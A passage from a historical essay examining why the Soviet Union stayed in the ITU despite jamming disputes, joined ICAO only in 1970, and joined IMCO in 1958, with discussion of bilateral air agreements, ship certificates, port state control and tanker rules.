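Space raised fewer of these problems because few countries were using it yet. The 1959 conference had set aside about 1% of the frequency table for space, and only for research. In October 1963, 70 states sent more than 400 delegates to Geneva to allocate frequencies for satellites and crewed flight. By 8 November they had agreed on 6,076 megacycles per second for space services and radio astronomy, about 15% of the table, according to ITU's *Extraordinary Administrative Radio Conference to allocate frequency bands for space radiocommunication purposes*. Nearly half of that was for communication satellites, which had to share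 their bands with other services. The operators of these satellites later divided along bloc lines.

The delegates also chose 20,007 kilocycles per second as a distress frequency for spacecraft, very close to the frequency Sputnik had transmitted on in 1957. They agreed that governments would report space frequencies to the registration board, which the Soviet Union had tried to defund twelve years before.

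The superpowers' interests explain much of this. A satellite passes over both blocs and its signal is faint at the ground, so careless use of a transmitter in either country could drown out the other's signals. Neither side could prevent this with a gateway at the border. Few established stations had to give up frequencies, so agreeing was easier than it had been in 1951.

Relations between the superpowers had also improved. The treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water came into force on 10 October, three days after the conference opened. Because better relations and the shared interest coincided, we cannot tell from the 1963 agreement which mattered more. ITU's account covers what delegates agreed but not how they bargained, so it is also hard to say how much either superpower conceded.

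### Jamming

Jamming means transmitting noise on a frequency so that listeners cannot make out a broadcast. The Voice of America, the US government's foreign broadcaster, added regular programmes in Russian in February 1947, according to *Cold War Propaganda*. The Ashburton Guardian's *U.S. Broadcasts to Russia* (1948) reported that by March 1948 the State Department was asking Moscow to stop jamming them. On 24 April 1949 the Soviet Union began jamming on a much larger scale, targeting the BBC as well.

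*British surveillance of postwar Soviet radio jamming* (2024) reconstructs the campaign from the logs of a BBC monitoring station at Tatsfield, south of London. The jamming was selective. The jammers targeted American transmitters in Munich during Russian-language relays but not when the same transmitters carried programmes for American troops, and they left the BBC's programmes in other languages alone. They jammed Munich even on frequencies that Moscow was using for its own broadcasts, regardless of the effect on Soviet listeners' reception.

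This behaviour shows the limits of the argument that two stations on one frequency both lose, which assumes that each side wants its own programme heard. A government that mainly wants to keep people from hearing the foreign programme succeeds when both signals fail. A shared register gives it no reason to stop jamming and, if anything, shows it which frequencies to jam.

The ITU's rules on jamming were unclear. *Jamming and the Protection of Frequency Assignments* (Codding, 1955) pointed out that since 1947 the union's treaties had required members to avoid harmful interference with other members' services, whereas the older text had asked them to do so only "as far as possible". But other articles allowed a government to stop private messages that it considered dangerous to the state. At the Madrid conference of 1932, a draft of one such article would also have let governments jam dangerous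 broadcasts, though the adopted convention omitted this. Codding thought that if it had stayed, the delegates at Atlantic City in 1947 could hardly have ignored the contradiction between a right to jam and a duty not to interfere.

Governments that jammed hostile broadcasts claimed a sovereign right to keep them out, much as they could keep out hostile aircraft. Schenone answered that jamming signals cross borders too, so a state that jams to defend its sovereignty violates another state's. Codding described a case in which one country's jamming of another's propaganda disrupted the registered broadcasts of a third. The third country had to ask the country broadcasting the propaganda to go off the air so that the jamming would stop.

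The UN General Assembly condemned jamming in December 1950 by 49 votes to 5, according to *jamming radio broadcasting VKL*, a survey of the practice. But early in 1952 the British Foreign Office's legal adviser concluded that existing conventions "did not specifically condemn jamming" and that there was no suitable court to hear a complaint. At the Buenos Aires conference later that year, ITU members adopted a recommendation that cited both the public's right to correspond and the state's right to stop messages, which left the conflict unresolved.

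Jamming did not end Soviet membership because neither side would have gained from a break. The treaties contained no effective penalty for it, as recent interference with satellite navigation has shown again. If the other members had found a way to expel the Soviet Union, it could have kept jamming and would no longer have had a treaty duty to protect the frequencies of their ships and aircraft. The Soviet Union could already jam as much as it liked without leaving. The United States was also poorly placed to accuse it, having itself used other countries' frequencies in Germany when it thought the broadcasts important enough.

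In 1982 Czechoslovakia proposed that the ITU legalise jamming, which suggests that at least one government in the bloc doubted its legality. Between 1984 and 1986 the board ran four three-week rounds of monitoring and found that the Soviet Union, Poland and Czechoslovakia had broken the treaty's rule on harmful interference. *Escaping the Soviet Radio Trap*, published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, called this the first finding by an international body that the Soviet Union was violating a treaty. No penalty followed. Monitors near Munich heard the jamming stop altogether on 21 November 1988. Mikhail Gorbachev was by then relaxing censorship at home, which is much more likely to be the cause than the board's finding.

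## Civil aviation: the Soviet Union outside ICAO until 1970

The Soviet Union stayed out of ICAO until 1970, although it kept its ITU seat through every quarrel over frequencies. A government can turn back a foreign aircraft at its border, but it cannot stop a foreign radio signal. When the Soviet Union joined ICAO, its state airline, Aeroflot, had already been flying to New York for two years. Of the three organisations, ICAO therefore fits least well with the claim that technical need draws rivals into common bodies.

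### The delegation that turned back

The United States invited neutral as well as Allied governments to the Chicago conference of 1944. ICAO's copy of the invitation lists the Soviet Union along with Switzerland, Spain and Portugal.

The Soviet Union withdrew from the Chicago conference after its delegates had already reached Canada. *The Soviet Attitude in the Creation of the Postwar Aviation Order* (Takada, 2010) reconstructs the last fortnight before the conference from American diplomatic papers. On 19 October the Soviet government complained to the American embassy about the invitations to neutrals, adding that it had received no draft agreement and that its delegates were struggling to prepare. It still sent Washington their travel dates on 24 October, but two days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet ambassador, announced that they would not attend. According to TIME, the six delegates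 turned round at Winnipeg, while the Gisborne Herald's *Bilateral Talks* (1944) placed them in Edmonton.

The Soviet government said its reason was that Switzerland, Spain and Portugal were hostile to it. The State Department replied that everyone already knew those countries were coming, and asked for the real reason. In Moscow, the American diplomat George Kennan used a world map to show Andrei Vyshinsky, a senior Soviet foreign ministry official, why air routes needed these neutral countries. Vyshinsky did not dispute the geography, but said that politics made it impossible to negotiate with them and that his government would not take part even indirectly.

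The Soviet grievance against Spain was real, but it does not explain the withdrawal very well. Francisco Franco had sent about 45,000 volunteers to fight on the German side of the eastern front, and the Soviet press attacked him constantly. Yet Moscow sent its delegates' travel dates five days after it first complained about the neutrals. When it joined ICAO in 1970, Franco still ruled Spain, and Spain, Portugal and Switzerland were all members.

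Takada thinks the better clue is how Moscow treated its airspace. During the war the United States wanted to deliver aircraft by flying them into Siberia. The Soviet government replied that it had far more pilots than planes, and sent its own crews to collect the aircraft in Alaska. In 1943 it barred Allied aircraft from Soviet-occupied Tehran. In 1944 it let American bombers use bases in Ukraine, but only for some months.

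The Soviet plan for peacetime was similar. On 1 August 1944 Soviet negotiators proposed a route from Washington to Moscow through the Azores, Algiers, Cairo, Tehran and Astrakhan. An American airline would fly as far as Cairo and a Soviet one would fly the rest. More generally, international traffic into the Soviet Union would transfer to Soviet aircraft at airports near the border. Soviet railways had a similar gateway at the western frontier, where trains changed wheels. Adolf Berle, who ran American aviation policy at the State Department, doubted that a conference could reach agreement if the Soviet Union took part. Later that year he compared the positions of nine governments. Most wanted treaties to settle the right to cross a country or land there to refuel, but the Soviet Union wanted only Soviet aircraft to carry passengers and cargo through its airspace.

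Moscow's quarrel was over who could fly where, not over common technical rules. After talks in June, Berle thought that the Soviet side might accept an international body with advisory and reporting functions. Evening Post's *American Victory* (1944) reported in August that the two governments agreed on limiting the body to consultative and technical work, whereas some British and Canadian planners wanted one that could allocate routes. Franklin Roosevelt had raised flying rights with Stalin at the Tehran summit of 1943. Berle wrote in *Memorandum by the Assistant Secretary of State (Berle)* that the president had suggested that Soviet planes crossing American territory should have the right to land and refuel. Washington obviously hoped for the same right in return.

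Betsy Gidwitz, who published a study of the politics of air transport in 1980, had another explanation. As *The Skies that Bind* (Nicklin, 2009) summarises her view, Moscow feared that the United States would dominate any new organisation. The Americans had the most aircraft and the largest factories, and Soviet membership would have lent legitimacy to rules written to suit the United States.

Both explanations are plausible. If Moscow mainly feared American competition, its objections should have faded as Aeroflot grew. If it mainly wanted to control its airspace, it should have kept refusing overflight rights however strong Aeroflot became. Each prediction came partly true, because the Soviet Union eventually joined ICAO but never gave other states a general right to cross its territory. Its airspace policy was also older than American dominance. The Soviet Union stayed out of the Paris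 air convention of 1919, and a 1921 decree allowed foreign aircraft to cross the frontier only with special permission (Brisson 2011, *Civil Aviation Safety in Russia*).

Takada adds that Moscow may have wanted to stay out of the quarrel between Washington and London, which took up much of the conference. He cites Soviet diplomats who followed that rivalry closely, including the former ambassador Maxim Litvinov. But Litvinov's main report on it is dated 15 November, three weeks after the Soviet withdrawal, so it is weak evidence of the motive.

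In hindsight, Moscow gave up less by staying out of ICAO, and would have risked less by joining, than either side probably thought in 1944. The delegates at Chicago confirmed that each state controls its own airspace. They put the right of scheduled airlines to fly across other countries into a separate treaty, the International Air Services Transit Agreement, which ICAO members could decline. In 1946 Poland tested how much control a member kept by demanding that American aircraft on unscheduled flights ask permission before entering its airspace. American military officials in Germany called this a breach of the Chicago Convention. E. H. Finch, a State Department official, pointed out that the convention let a state require special permission for safety reasons and was not yet in force.

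### Flying abroad without joining

Governments usually trade landing rights through bilateral air agreements that set the routes, the airlines and the number of flights. The agreement Britain and the United States signed in Bermuda in 1946 became the usual model. Two ICAO members could keep such an agreement fairly short because the annexes to the Chicago Convention already covered matters like radio and weather reports, but an agreement with a non-member had to spell out much more.

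Staying out of ICAO therefore meant longer negotiations for the Soviet Union, but it had few to conduct in the first ten years. It made agreements with Poland and Czechoslovakia in 1946 but still restricted its allies' airlines. In 1947 the Czechoslovak airline, CSA, could not fly over the Soviet Union, and American diplomats suspected that Moscow doubted the loyalty of CSA's management. By 1952 CSA had permission to cross the country on its way to China, but not to serve Soviet destinations. In 1955 Poland's LOT became the first foreign airline to serve Moscow in more than ten years. Finland's airline followed in 1956, the first from a Western country. The Soviet Union later made agreements with India (1958), Cuba and Ghana (1962), Pakistan (1963) and other countries.

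Nicklin, again following Gidwitz, writes that the Soviet Union began regular flights to the West once it had aircraft that could compete. Its first jet airliner, the Tupolev Tu-104, entered service in 1956. Stalin's death in 1953 had also eased relations.

American policy also limited Soviet air traffic. Washington restricted aircraft sales to the Eastern bloc and pressed other governments not to sign air agreements with it. In 1966 it objected unsuccessfully to Japan's agreement with Moscow. Joining ICAO in 1947 would not have removed these obstacles, so membership would have brought the Soviet Union few extra flights while it was most isolated.

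The negotiations with the United States were the slowest. By 1959 both governments said they wanted a route between New York and Moscow. The agreement had to set out many basic safety rules in detail because the Soviet Union was not in ICAO. The two governments also had to agree on fares, since Aeroflot was not in IATA, the airlines' association that coordinated them. American airlines doubted that enough tourists would go, given Soviet visa rules and the shortage of hotels. The two sides were nevertheless close to a deal when the Berlin crisis of 1961 stopped the talks for several years, so the Cold War probably delayed the route more than the lack of shared rules did.

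The United States and the Soviet Union signed their air transport agreement on 4 November 1966. The agreement, printed in the United Nations' *Treaty Series* (1972), lets each government set the flight paths and border crossing points on its own territory. It leaves schedules, fares, ground servicing and other technical and commercial questions to the two airlines, subject to both governments' approval. A supplementary agreement and an exchange of notes accompanied it. Nicklin reports that the governments had to include rules on security and operations and specify how often each airline could fly, all of which would have taken less space in an agreement between two ICAO members. The same governments' later *Civil Air Transport Agreement* (1990) begins by stating that both are parties to the Chicago Convention.

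The treaty text *Air transport services* records that the two governments amended the 1966 terms on 6 May 1968. Flights began in July, with Aeroflot sharing the route with Pan American World Airways (Pan Am). The historian Steven Harris found that Aeroflot gained prestige and earned foreign currency, which the Soviet state badly wanted, and that in the following years it carried more passengers and earned more revenue than Pan Am. The Soviet Union was still outside ICAO when the flights began, so it evidently did not need to be a member to reach the most valuable destination, the United States.

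The Soviet Union managed so well outside ICAO partly because its practices were never very different from ICAO's. In June 1948 the American embassy in Prague reported only a few differences between the Eastern bloc's aviation practices and ICAO's. An aviation magazine made a similar judgment of Soviet air traffic control plans in 1975. According to Nicklin, the existing equipment in the region was often older or simpler than ICAO members' but worked in nearly the same way. The bloc's airlines also followed the Warsaw Convention, a 1929 treaty on airlines' liability to passengers and shippers. Engineers solving the same problems had often reached the same answers, so many of the rules were easy to follow.

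Where practices did differ, an agreement with an ICAO member still had to fit the convention and its annexes. Aeroflot had to meet foreign rules on its foreign routes, but its far larger domestic network could go on unchanged. This gateway arrangement makes it easy to stay out. Moscow mainly gave up a vote on the rules, though its observer status at ICAO let it follow the discussions.

### The allies that joined first

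Czechoslovakia and Poland sent delegates to Chicago, as ICAO's *List of Delegates* shows, and both belonged to ICAO from its start in 1947. Neither was yet a fully communist state in 1944, and both had belonged to ICAO's predecessor between the wars, so it is less surprising that they joined than that they stayed after communist parties had taken full control. In the summer of 1947 Moscow pressed its allies to refuse the Marshall Plan, the American programme of aid for rebuilding Europe, which would have opened their finances to inspection, but it does not seem to have pressed them to leave ICAO. Nicklin suggests that an organisation confined to civil flying bothered Moscow less.

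Both countries had more to gain from membership than the Soviet Union did. They were too small for long domestic networks, and their airlines wanted to serve cities such as Paris and Amsterdam. In early 1949 LOT was already flying to Paris twice a week. Under an informal arrangement, Britain had quietly let it cross West Germany in return for two British courier flights a week to Warsaw. ICAO membership therefore did not by itself get LOT to Paris. But a country whose flights soon cross a border has an obvious interest in what happens on the other side.

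Size and geography don't fully explain why some states joined early, because Romania, Bulgaria and Hungary waited until 1965, 1967 and 1969, when Western tourists had become a useful source of income. Those dates fit the idea that states join as more traffic crosses the boundary, but they fit a political thaw equally well. In 1965 the bloc's airlines also made the Berlin Agreement to share maintenance abroad and settle accounts with each other. It set no technical standards, so it was not an alternative to ICAO, and Romania joined ICAO in the same year.

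East Germany did not join ICAO until 1990. It did not join the United Nations until 1973, and the Chicago Convention made entry difficult for states outside the UN that had not been wartime allies or neutrals. Disputes over Germany's division continued after 1973.

### Why Moscow changed its mind

The best-known explanation comes from the New York Times of 21 October 1970. According to Nicklin's summary of the report, the Soviet Union had stayed out mainly because replacing its equipment to meet ICAO standards would have cost too much, but aircraft hijackings had become a more serious problem than that expense.

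Hijackings were a growing problem for many governments, and ICAO was the natural place to work on them. In December 1970, a month after Soviet membership took effect, governments meeting in The Hague adopted a treaty requiring states to prosecute or extradite hijackers. The Soviet Union signed it, but could have done so without joining ICAO, because the treaty was open to all states. Membership did give Moscow a say in later work on aviation security, which is a smaller benefit than the report suggests.

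The timing of the newspaper report is also a reason for some caution. On 15 October, the day the Soviet government deposited its accession in Washington, a father and son hijacked an Aeroflot flight to Turkey and killed a flight attendant. The government had already decided to join, so the hijacking cannot have caused that decision, but any reporter would have been thinking about the hijacking when the report appeared six days later.

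Moscow may have been considering membership before hijacking became urgent. *May Join Air Organisation* (1967), a short item in the New Zealand newspaper *The Press*, reported from New York in May 1967 that the Soviet Union would probably join ICAO before the end of that year. The wave of hijackings began mostly in 1968 and 1969, so if the item was right, the hijackings at most brought the decision forward. The item also said that joining would require disclosing details of Aeroflot and of Soviet airfields, which may help to explain why the Soviet Union did not join in 1967. However, it was a single unsourced prediction, and it was wrong about the date.

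Aeroflot's growth better explains the longer trend. By the end of the 1960s the airline had modern jets and routes in Asia, Africa and the Americas. Each new country could mean another agreement with its own technical clauses, so staying out of ICAO became more burdensome as Aeroflot added routes. The Soviet government also worried less about American dominance now that its airline could compete. Nicklin argues that by then ICAO had existed long enough for Moscow to see that it was not a tool of the United States. In 1970 the political scientist Robert Thornton correctly predicted that the Soviet Union would move quickly to join ICAO if it saw an advantage in doing so, but that Aeroflot might wait before joining IATA.

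Relations with the West were improving too. Harris's *Aeroflot and Pan Am* treats the New York route as an early step towards détente, the easing of superpower tension in the 1970s. Détente made membership easier to justify in Moscow, but it alone cannot explain the decision, since the Soviet Union had joined IMCO long before détente and stayed out of the IMF and the World Bank throughout it. The years just before 1970 also included the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia and the American war in Vietnam.

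The cost of conversion probably mattered less than the newspaper report implied, even in the early years. After joining, the Soviet Union used its right under Article 38 to notify ICAO where its practices differed from the standards on technical points, such as its use of metric units. It could have done the same in 1947. By 1970, more Soviet aircraft already needed equipment that worked abroad, so joining added less cost. Soviet bloc countries began bringing their air traffic control closer to Western systems only after joining, with some American technical help.

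Brisson attributes the delay more generally to Moscow's view of treaty obligations as interference in its affairs. Moscow surely held that view, but it still accepted treaty obligations on radio and shipping, so the view cannot explain why aviation was different, and control of airspace is a better explanation.

The most likely explanation is that Aeroflot's expansion gradually made membership worthwhile, while hijackings and détente affected when the Soviet Union joined. The evidence is thin, mostly Western press reports and the order of events, and Soviet records of the decision could change this explanation. The amount of crossing traffic does not fully explain the decision either, because Aeroflot's bilateral agreements were still working in 1970 and it could have kept using them. Moscow must have wanted something more from membership, such as a vote on the rules or help with hijackers,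 and the 1970 newspaper report is the only direct evidence of what that was.

### What Moscow still refused

Moscow attached two political statements to its accession, both printed in the treaty record of the ICAO convention. In the first, it said that the mention of protectorates and mandates in Article 2 conflicted with the UN General Assembly's declaration of December 1960 on independence for colonial peoples. In the second, it called Articles 92(a) and 93, on who may join, discriminatory and argued that the convention should be open to every interested state. East Germany was the obvious beneficiary. In 1944, by contrast, Moscow had stayed away because the Americans had invited three governments it objected to.

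Neither statement concerned the technical rules, and Brisson notes that the Soviet Union made no reservation about any major legal principle. It had little need to, because it did not sign the Transit Agreement. Under that treaty, scheduled airlines may fly over a member's territory or land there to refuel without negotiating permission country by country. Brisson counted 126 parties in 2011, and neither the Soviet Union nor Russia had ever joined.

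The Soviet Union stayed out of the Transit Agreement because the shortest routes between Europe and Japan cross Siberia. Using them would cut a flight from Tokyo to London from seventeen hours to about twelve and a half. The agreement would have let other members' airlines cross by right, but outside it Moscow could sell access one country at a time. In 1966 it gave Japan a corridor 20 kilometres wide and about 7,600 kilometres long, where an aircraft in trouble could land only at Novosibirsk or Khabarovsk. It admitted several Western European airlines around 1970, by which time it seems to have worried more about competition and income than about spying. Russia was still charging foreign airlines to cross Siberia in 2011. Soviet forces also kept guarding the airspace after 1970, and in 1983 a fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into it.

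Aeroflot itself stayed out of IATA for almost another two decades, joining only in 1989. IATA is an association of airlines, and in those years it set the fares on most international routes. Aeroflot probably waited because it did not have to make a profit and could undercut other airlines as long as it had not agreed to their fares. Staying out did it little harm, since governments could agree on fares in their bilateral treaties. When it joined, it had already been flying to New York for 21 years, apart from a break in the early 1980s.

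## Shipping: certificates that foreign ports ask to see

A ship that trades abroad must enter foreign ports, where the local government can inspect it and stop it from leaving. Aeroflot could keep nearly all its flights at home, but a Soviet freighter carrying timber to London could not avoid British officials. This may be why the Soviet Union joined IMCO in December 1958, twelve years before it joined ICAO. The need to use foreign ports better explains why Moscow accepted the safety treaty, since the papers a Soviet captain had to show in London were issued under that treaty, and a state could accept it without joining IMCO.

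### How a certificate works

The treaty, SOLAS, grew out of the sinking of the Titanic in 1912. Governments agreed on a first version in 1914, but the First World War kept it from taking effect, and they wrote new versions in 1929, 1948, 1960 and 1974. With a few exceptions, SOLAS covers only ships on international voyages, so a government can accept it without changing how it regulates ships that stay on its rivers or along its coast.

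The country whose flag a ship flies, the flag state, must check the ship's hull, machinery, lifeboats, fire equipment and radio. Many governments leave this work to classification societies, private bodies such as Lloyd's Register that also survey ships for insurers. If the ship passes, the flag state issues certificates that last between one and five years, depending on the type. An official at a foreign port may ask to see the certificates and must accept them unless there are clear grounds for thinking the ship does not match them. In that case the official must hold the ship until it can sail without danger to the people on board, and must tell the flag state's consul.

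Once surveyors in Odessa have examined a ship and certified it, inspectors in Rotterdam and New York don't have to repeat the work. If a ship has no certificate, port officials can apply their own law, inspect everything and take as long as they like.

Ship safety rules differ from a rail gauge because a ship with too few lifeboats can still physically dock anywhere. Lifeboats cost money, and a flag state can attract shipowners by requiring fewer of them. Common safety rules are therefore closer to a prisoner's dilemma than to a coordination problem, and they depend on the port's power to hold a ship.

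### The Soviet Union at the safety conferences

The Soviet Union helped write these rules well before IMCO existed. It was one of the eighteen states that signed the 1929 version of SOLAS in London. The United States, which had not yet recognised the Soviet government, signed with a statement that sharing a treaty with an unrecognised regime did not amount to recognising it.

The Geneva conference that drafted the IMCO convention met from 19 February to 6 March 1948. Every member of the United Nations was invited, but the Soviet Union sent neither delegates nor observers, according to the final act published by the United Nations (1958). Poland and Czechoslovakia sent delegates. Padwa's *The Curriculum of Imco* (1960) records that Poland voted for the convention and that the Czechoslovaks were absent from the vote. Seven weeks after the Geneva conference ended, thirty governments met in London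 to revise SOLAS, and this time the Soviet Union attended. The London conference finished on 10 June, two weeks before the Soviet blockade of West Berlin began.

So even as relations collapsed, the Soviet Union helped write the rules that foreign ports would apply to its ships. But it ignored a proposed body whose functions, under Article 2 of that body's convention, were to be "consultative and advisory".

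### Joining IMCO

The IMCO convention needed 21 acceptances to take effect, seven of them from countries with at least a million gross tons of shipping. The Soviet Union had a large enough fleet to count towards the seven, but it joined after the convention had taken effect, and only about two weeks before the first Assembly opened in London on 6 January 1959. Every member except Burma attended, according to *Intergovernmental Maritime Consultative Organization*, a summary in the journal *International Organization*.

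Several other governments joined at about the same time. According to the Dutch Treaty Database, Norway accepted the convention on 29 December, Greece and Panama on 31 December, and Liberia and India on the day the Assembly opened. The obvious reason to join then was that the Assembly was about to choose the members of the organisation's first Council and of its Maritime Safety Committee, which would prepare the technical rules. The Soviet Union won a place on both. IMCO was also about to take charge of revising SOLAS.

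Membership cost very little. According to IMO, each member paid a basic sum that depended on its share of the United Nations budget, plus one share for every 1,000 tons of its merchant fleet. The basic sum was $10,000 for the largest contributors, including the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union joined without declarations or reservations, which 24 other states attached, but it later entered ICAO with two formal complaints.

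Joining ICAO also raised awkward questions about Soviet airspace and airfields, whereas nobody expected IMCO to open Soviet waters or ports. A thaw in relations after Stalin's death in 1953 may have helped, since Moscow joined UNESCO and the International Labour Organization in 1954. But the thaw applied equally to aviation, so it cannot explain why the Soviet Union joined IMCO and not ICAO. Moscow most likely joined IMCO because it had little to lose there and wanted a vote on rules that its ships already had to follow.

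### The quarrel over Liberia and Panama

The first serious dispute inside IMCO was between Western governments. The convention gave the Maritime Safety Committee fourteen members, at least eight of which had to be "the largest ship-owning nations". By registered tonnage, Liberia ranked third in the world and Panama eighth. Few of those ships had much to do with either country. Their owners, many of them American or Greek, had registered them there because taxes were low and crews were cheap, which critics called sailing under a flag of convenience.

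The International Court of Justice's *Request for Advisory Opinion* (1959) contains the organisation's own account of the vote. Britain proposed that the Assembly vote on the countries one at a time, in order of tonnage, until eight had a majority. Liberia and the United States wanted the countries with the eight largest fleets to take their seats automatically. The Assembly rejected the American and Liberian text by 17 votes to 11 and adopted the British one by 18 to 9.

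| Vote in the Assembly, 15 January 1959 | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberia as one of the eight | 11 | 14 | 3 |
| Panama as one of the eight | 9 | 14 | 5 |

France and West Germany took the two places instead.

Each side had a serious argument. Britain held that ships had "really to belong" to a country for it to count as a ship-owning nation, and that Liberia and Panama lacked the expertise to contribute much on safety. The Americans replied that the convention set a test of size, and that the committee could hardly leave out two countries that together had 15% of the world's active fleet. American policy had changed since 1948. Padwa cites a New York Times report from the Geneva conference that the United States especially opposed a Council seat for Panama, though not publicly. By 1959 American companies had a great many ships under the two flags, which probably contributed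 to the change.

Liberia asked for a legal opinion, and the Assembly put the question to the International Court of Justice. On 8 June 1960 the court answered, by nine votes to five, that the Assembly had not formed the committee as the convention required. The court gave its reasoning in *Constitution of the Maritime Safety Committee of the Inter-Governmental Maritime Consultative Organization* (1960) and in a press notice (1960). The convention stated that the eight "shall be" the largest ship-owning nations, so the Assembly had no free choice. Identifying those nations required an objective measure, and the judges thought registered tonnage was the only practical one. The Assembly had also used registered tonnage to divide the organisation's costs, so it was charging Liberia as a large shipping nation even though it had not treated Liberia as one when choosing the committee.

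The opinion was only advisory, but the Assembly followed it. At its next regular session, it dissolved the committee and elected a new one that included Liberia.

The Soviet Union was not among the thirteen governments that sent the court written statements or the seven that spoke at the hearings. The Soviet judge, Feodor Kojevnikov, sat on the case but wrote no opinion. The court gave only the totals of the votes on Liberia and Panama, which do not show how the Soviet delegate voted. A vote against them seems more likely, because it would have reduced American influence on the committee. But the Soviet Union's own seat was not at stake. Its fleet was not among the eight largest by either side's measure, and it had entered the committee as one of the six additional members, alongside Argentina, Canada, Greece, Pakistan and the United Arab Republic. It also kept its place in the new committee.

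The argument mattered much less after 1974, when members agreed to open the committee to everyone. But Liberia's standing kept growing. In 2023 other members encouraged it to stand for the top category of the IMO Council, and Russia lost its seat there, as Splash247's *Russia fails to win re-election to IMO Council* reported.

### Why ports began to check for themselves

Britain lost the legal argument over Liberia and Panama, but it had identified a weakness in the certificate system. A certificate is only as reliable as the government that issues it, and a flag state that has few surveyors and depends on registration fees has little reason to turn owners away. The Torrey Canyon, which spilled 120,000 tonnes of oil in 1967, and the Amoco Cadiz, which broke up off Brittany in March 1978, both flew the Liberian flag.

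Ports had always been able to inspect a suspicious ship, but two things changed in the 1970s and early 1980s. The first was a legal rule that governments should give ships from countries that had not joined a convention "no more favourable treatment" than ships from countries that had. The rule appeared in the 1973 pollution convention (in force from 1983), the 1978 protocol to SOLAS (in force from 1981) and the 1978 convention on crew training (in force from 1984).

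Suppose that meeting the safety rules costs an owner 100 a year for each ship, and that a ship without a certificate loses 30 a year to delays and extra inspections. If ports enforce the rules only on ships from member countries, an owner saves 70 by using the flag of a non-member. If ports enforce them on every ship, that owner has to spend the 100 anyway and still loses the 30, so the outside flag costs 30 more than a member's flag. Owners can still avoid the rules by trading only between countries that ignore them, so the effect depends on how many of the important ports enforce them.

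Ports also began to coordinate their inspections. In March 1978 several North Sea governments signed a memorandum in The Hague on checking living and working conditions aboard foreign ships. The Amoco Cadiz disaster later that month led to demands for much broader inspections. In January 1982 fourteen western European maritime authorities signed the Paris Memorandum, which took effect that July. Each undertook to inspect a quarter of the foreign merchant ships that called at its ports. They also shared their results, so a ship that had passed in Rotterdam would not normally be inspected again in Antwerp a week later. This is the modern system of port state control. The Soviet Union was not a member, but its ships were subject to inspection in members' ports. Russia joined only in 1996.

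Shipping is a weak example of outsiders having no choice but to join, because pressure from organised port inspection cannot have brought the Soviet Union in. The Soviet Union signed its first SOLAS text more than fifty years before the Paris Memorandum and joined IMCO 23 years before the no-more-favourable-treatment rule took effect in SOLAS. At most, pressure from port inspection made leaving unattractive later.

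### A fleet that carried other countries' cargo

The Soviet merchant fleet was still small when Moscow joined IMCO. *Soviet Merchant Shipping Developments in 1976* (1977), a now declassified paper that the American delegation gave to NATO's economic committee, traces the fleet's growth in deadweight tons, a measure of how much a ship can carry.

| End of year | Ships | Million deadweight tons |
|---|---|---|
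| 1959 | 590 | 3.3 |
| 1964 | 900 | 6.9 |
| 1970 | 1,400 | 11.9 |
| 1976 | 1,700 | 16.5 |

Even after growing fivefold, the fleet had less than 3% of the world's tonnage and ranked ninth. Western shipowners worried mainly about its liners, ships that sail a fixed route to a timetable. In April 1977 the Soviet Union ran 72 international cargo lines. At least 31 mostly carried goods between foreign countries or in transit through Soviet territory, such as containers from Japan that crossed Siberia by rail. At least 27 mainly served Soviet trade, and the purpose of the rest was unclear. One line ran from Rotterdam to the Persian Gulf. Another took American exports from the west coast to Australia, because the ships arriving from Japan would otherwise have gone home half empty.

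The Soviet Union presumably wanted this business because Western customers paid freight charges in currencies it could spend abroad. The business also made it depend heavily on foreign governments, because a line from Rotterdam to the Gulf never touches a Soviet port and can run only if those governments accept Soviet certificates. The Soviet Union could not have built a fleet like this outside SOLAS without constant trouble.

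Yet the Soviet Union largely refused to join the conferences, cartels in which liner companies on many routes agreed on prices and sailings. Only seven of the 72 Soviet lines were full members of one, and the others could undercut the cartels' rates. The chairman of the US Federal Maritime Commission, Karl Bakke, went to Leningrad in 1976 and Moscow in 1977 to press for higher rates. The Soviet Far East company raised its Pacific rates by about 15%, but this closed the gap with the conferences by only two or three percentage points. US objections also caused some of the delay in joining. Five North Atlantic conferences had agreed to admit the Baltic Steamship Company, two of them on terms that let it charge less, but withdrew the offer when the US Department of Justice objected. Moscow accepted common technical rules long before it accepted common prices, as it did with Aeroflot and IATA.

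The fleet's dependence on foreign ports therefore explains some of the difference between shipping and aviation. But most of the fleet's growth came after 1958, so the network of cargo lines that worried NATO in 1977 cannot explain the decision to join that year, unless Soviet planners already intended to build it. The ordinary needs of Soviet trade and the light burden of membership were probably reason enough.

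### The tanker rules of 1973 and 1978

Safety certificates required the Soviet Union to do things that most careful shipowners did anyway, but the tanker design rules that governments negotiated in 1973 and 1978 required much more.

Once a tanker has delivered its oil, it needs water in its tanks to stay stable on the way back. In calm weather this ballast weighs about a fifth of what the ship can carry, and in rough seas about half. Most tankers of the time had separate clean tanks for only about a tenth of that capacity, so they filled their dirty cargo tanks with seawater and later pumped the mixture out. Crews also washed the tanks at sea, and cleaning half the tanks of a 200,000-ton ship could flush out 300 to 1,000 tons of oil. Before the 1973 conference, IMCO's safety committee set the goal of ending deliberate pollution by 1975 if possible, and by the end of the decade at the latest,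 according to Maritime Reporter (1973). The most direct remedy was to build tankers with enough separate ballast tanks, but such a ship has to be larger and more expensive to carry the same amount of oil.

The 1973 convention required separate ballast tanks on new tankers of 70,000 deadweight tons or more. The 1978 conference, which followed a run of accidents near the American coast, lowered the threshold to 20,000 tons for new crude oil carriers and 30,000 for new ships carrying refined products. Owners of existing crude carriers of 40,000 tons or more had to fit separate ballast tanks or install equipment that washed the cargo tanks with crude oil instead of water.

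Most Soviet tankers were too small for these rules to matter much. NATO put their average size at 18,700 tons at the end of 1976, compared with 60,000 for the world fleet. Only two of the 23 tankers the Soviet Union acquired that year were over 100,000 tons, and its new class of 25,000-ton product tankers fell below even the 1978 limit. The rules would have cost Japanese, Norwegian or Greek owners far more. Soviet support at the two conferences would therefore be weak evidence that IMCO membership could make Moscow accept expensive rules, and Soviet opposition would more likely have been about principle than money.

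Three years after the 1973 conference, only Jordan, Kenya and Tunisia had ratified its convention, and together they had less than 1% of the world's shipping. The countries with large tanker fleets had helped to draft the rules but had not ratified them, whichever bloc they belonged to. To get the convention ratified, governments merged it with the 1978 changes into a single treaty, MARPOL 73/78, and postponed its most difficult section, on chemicals.

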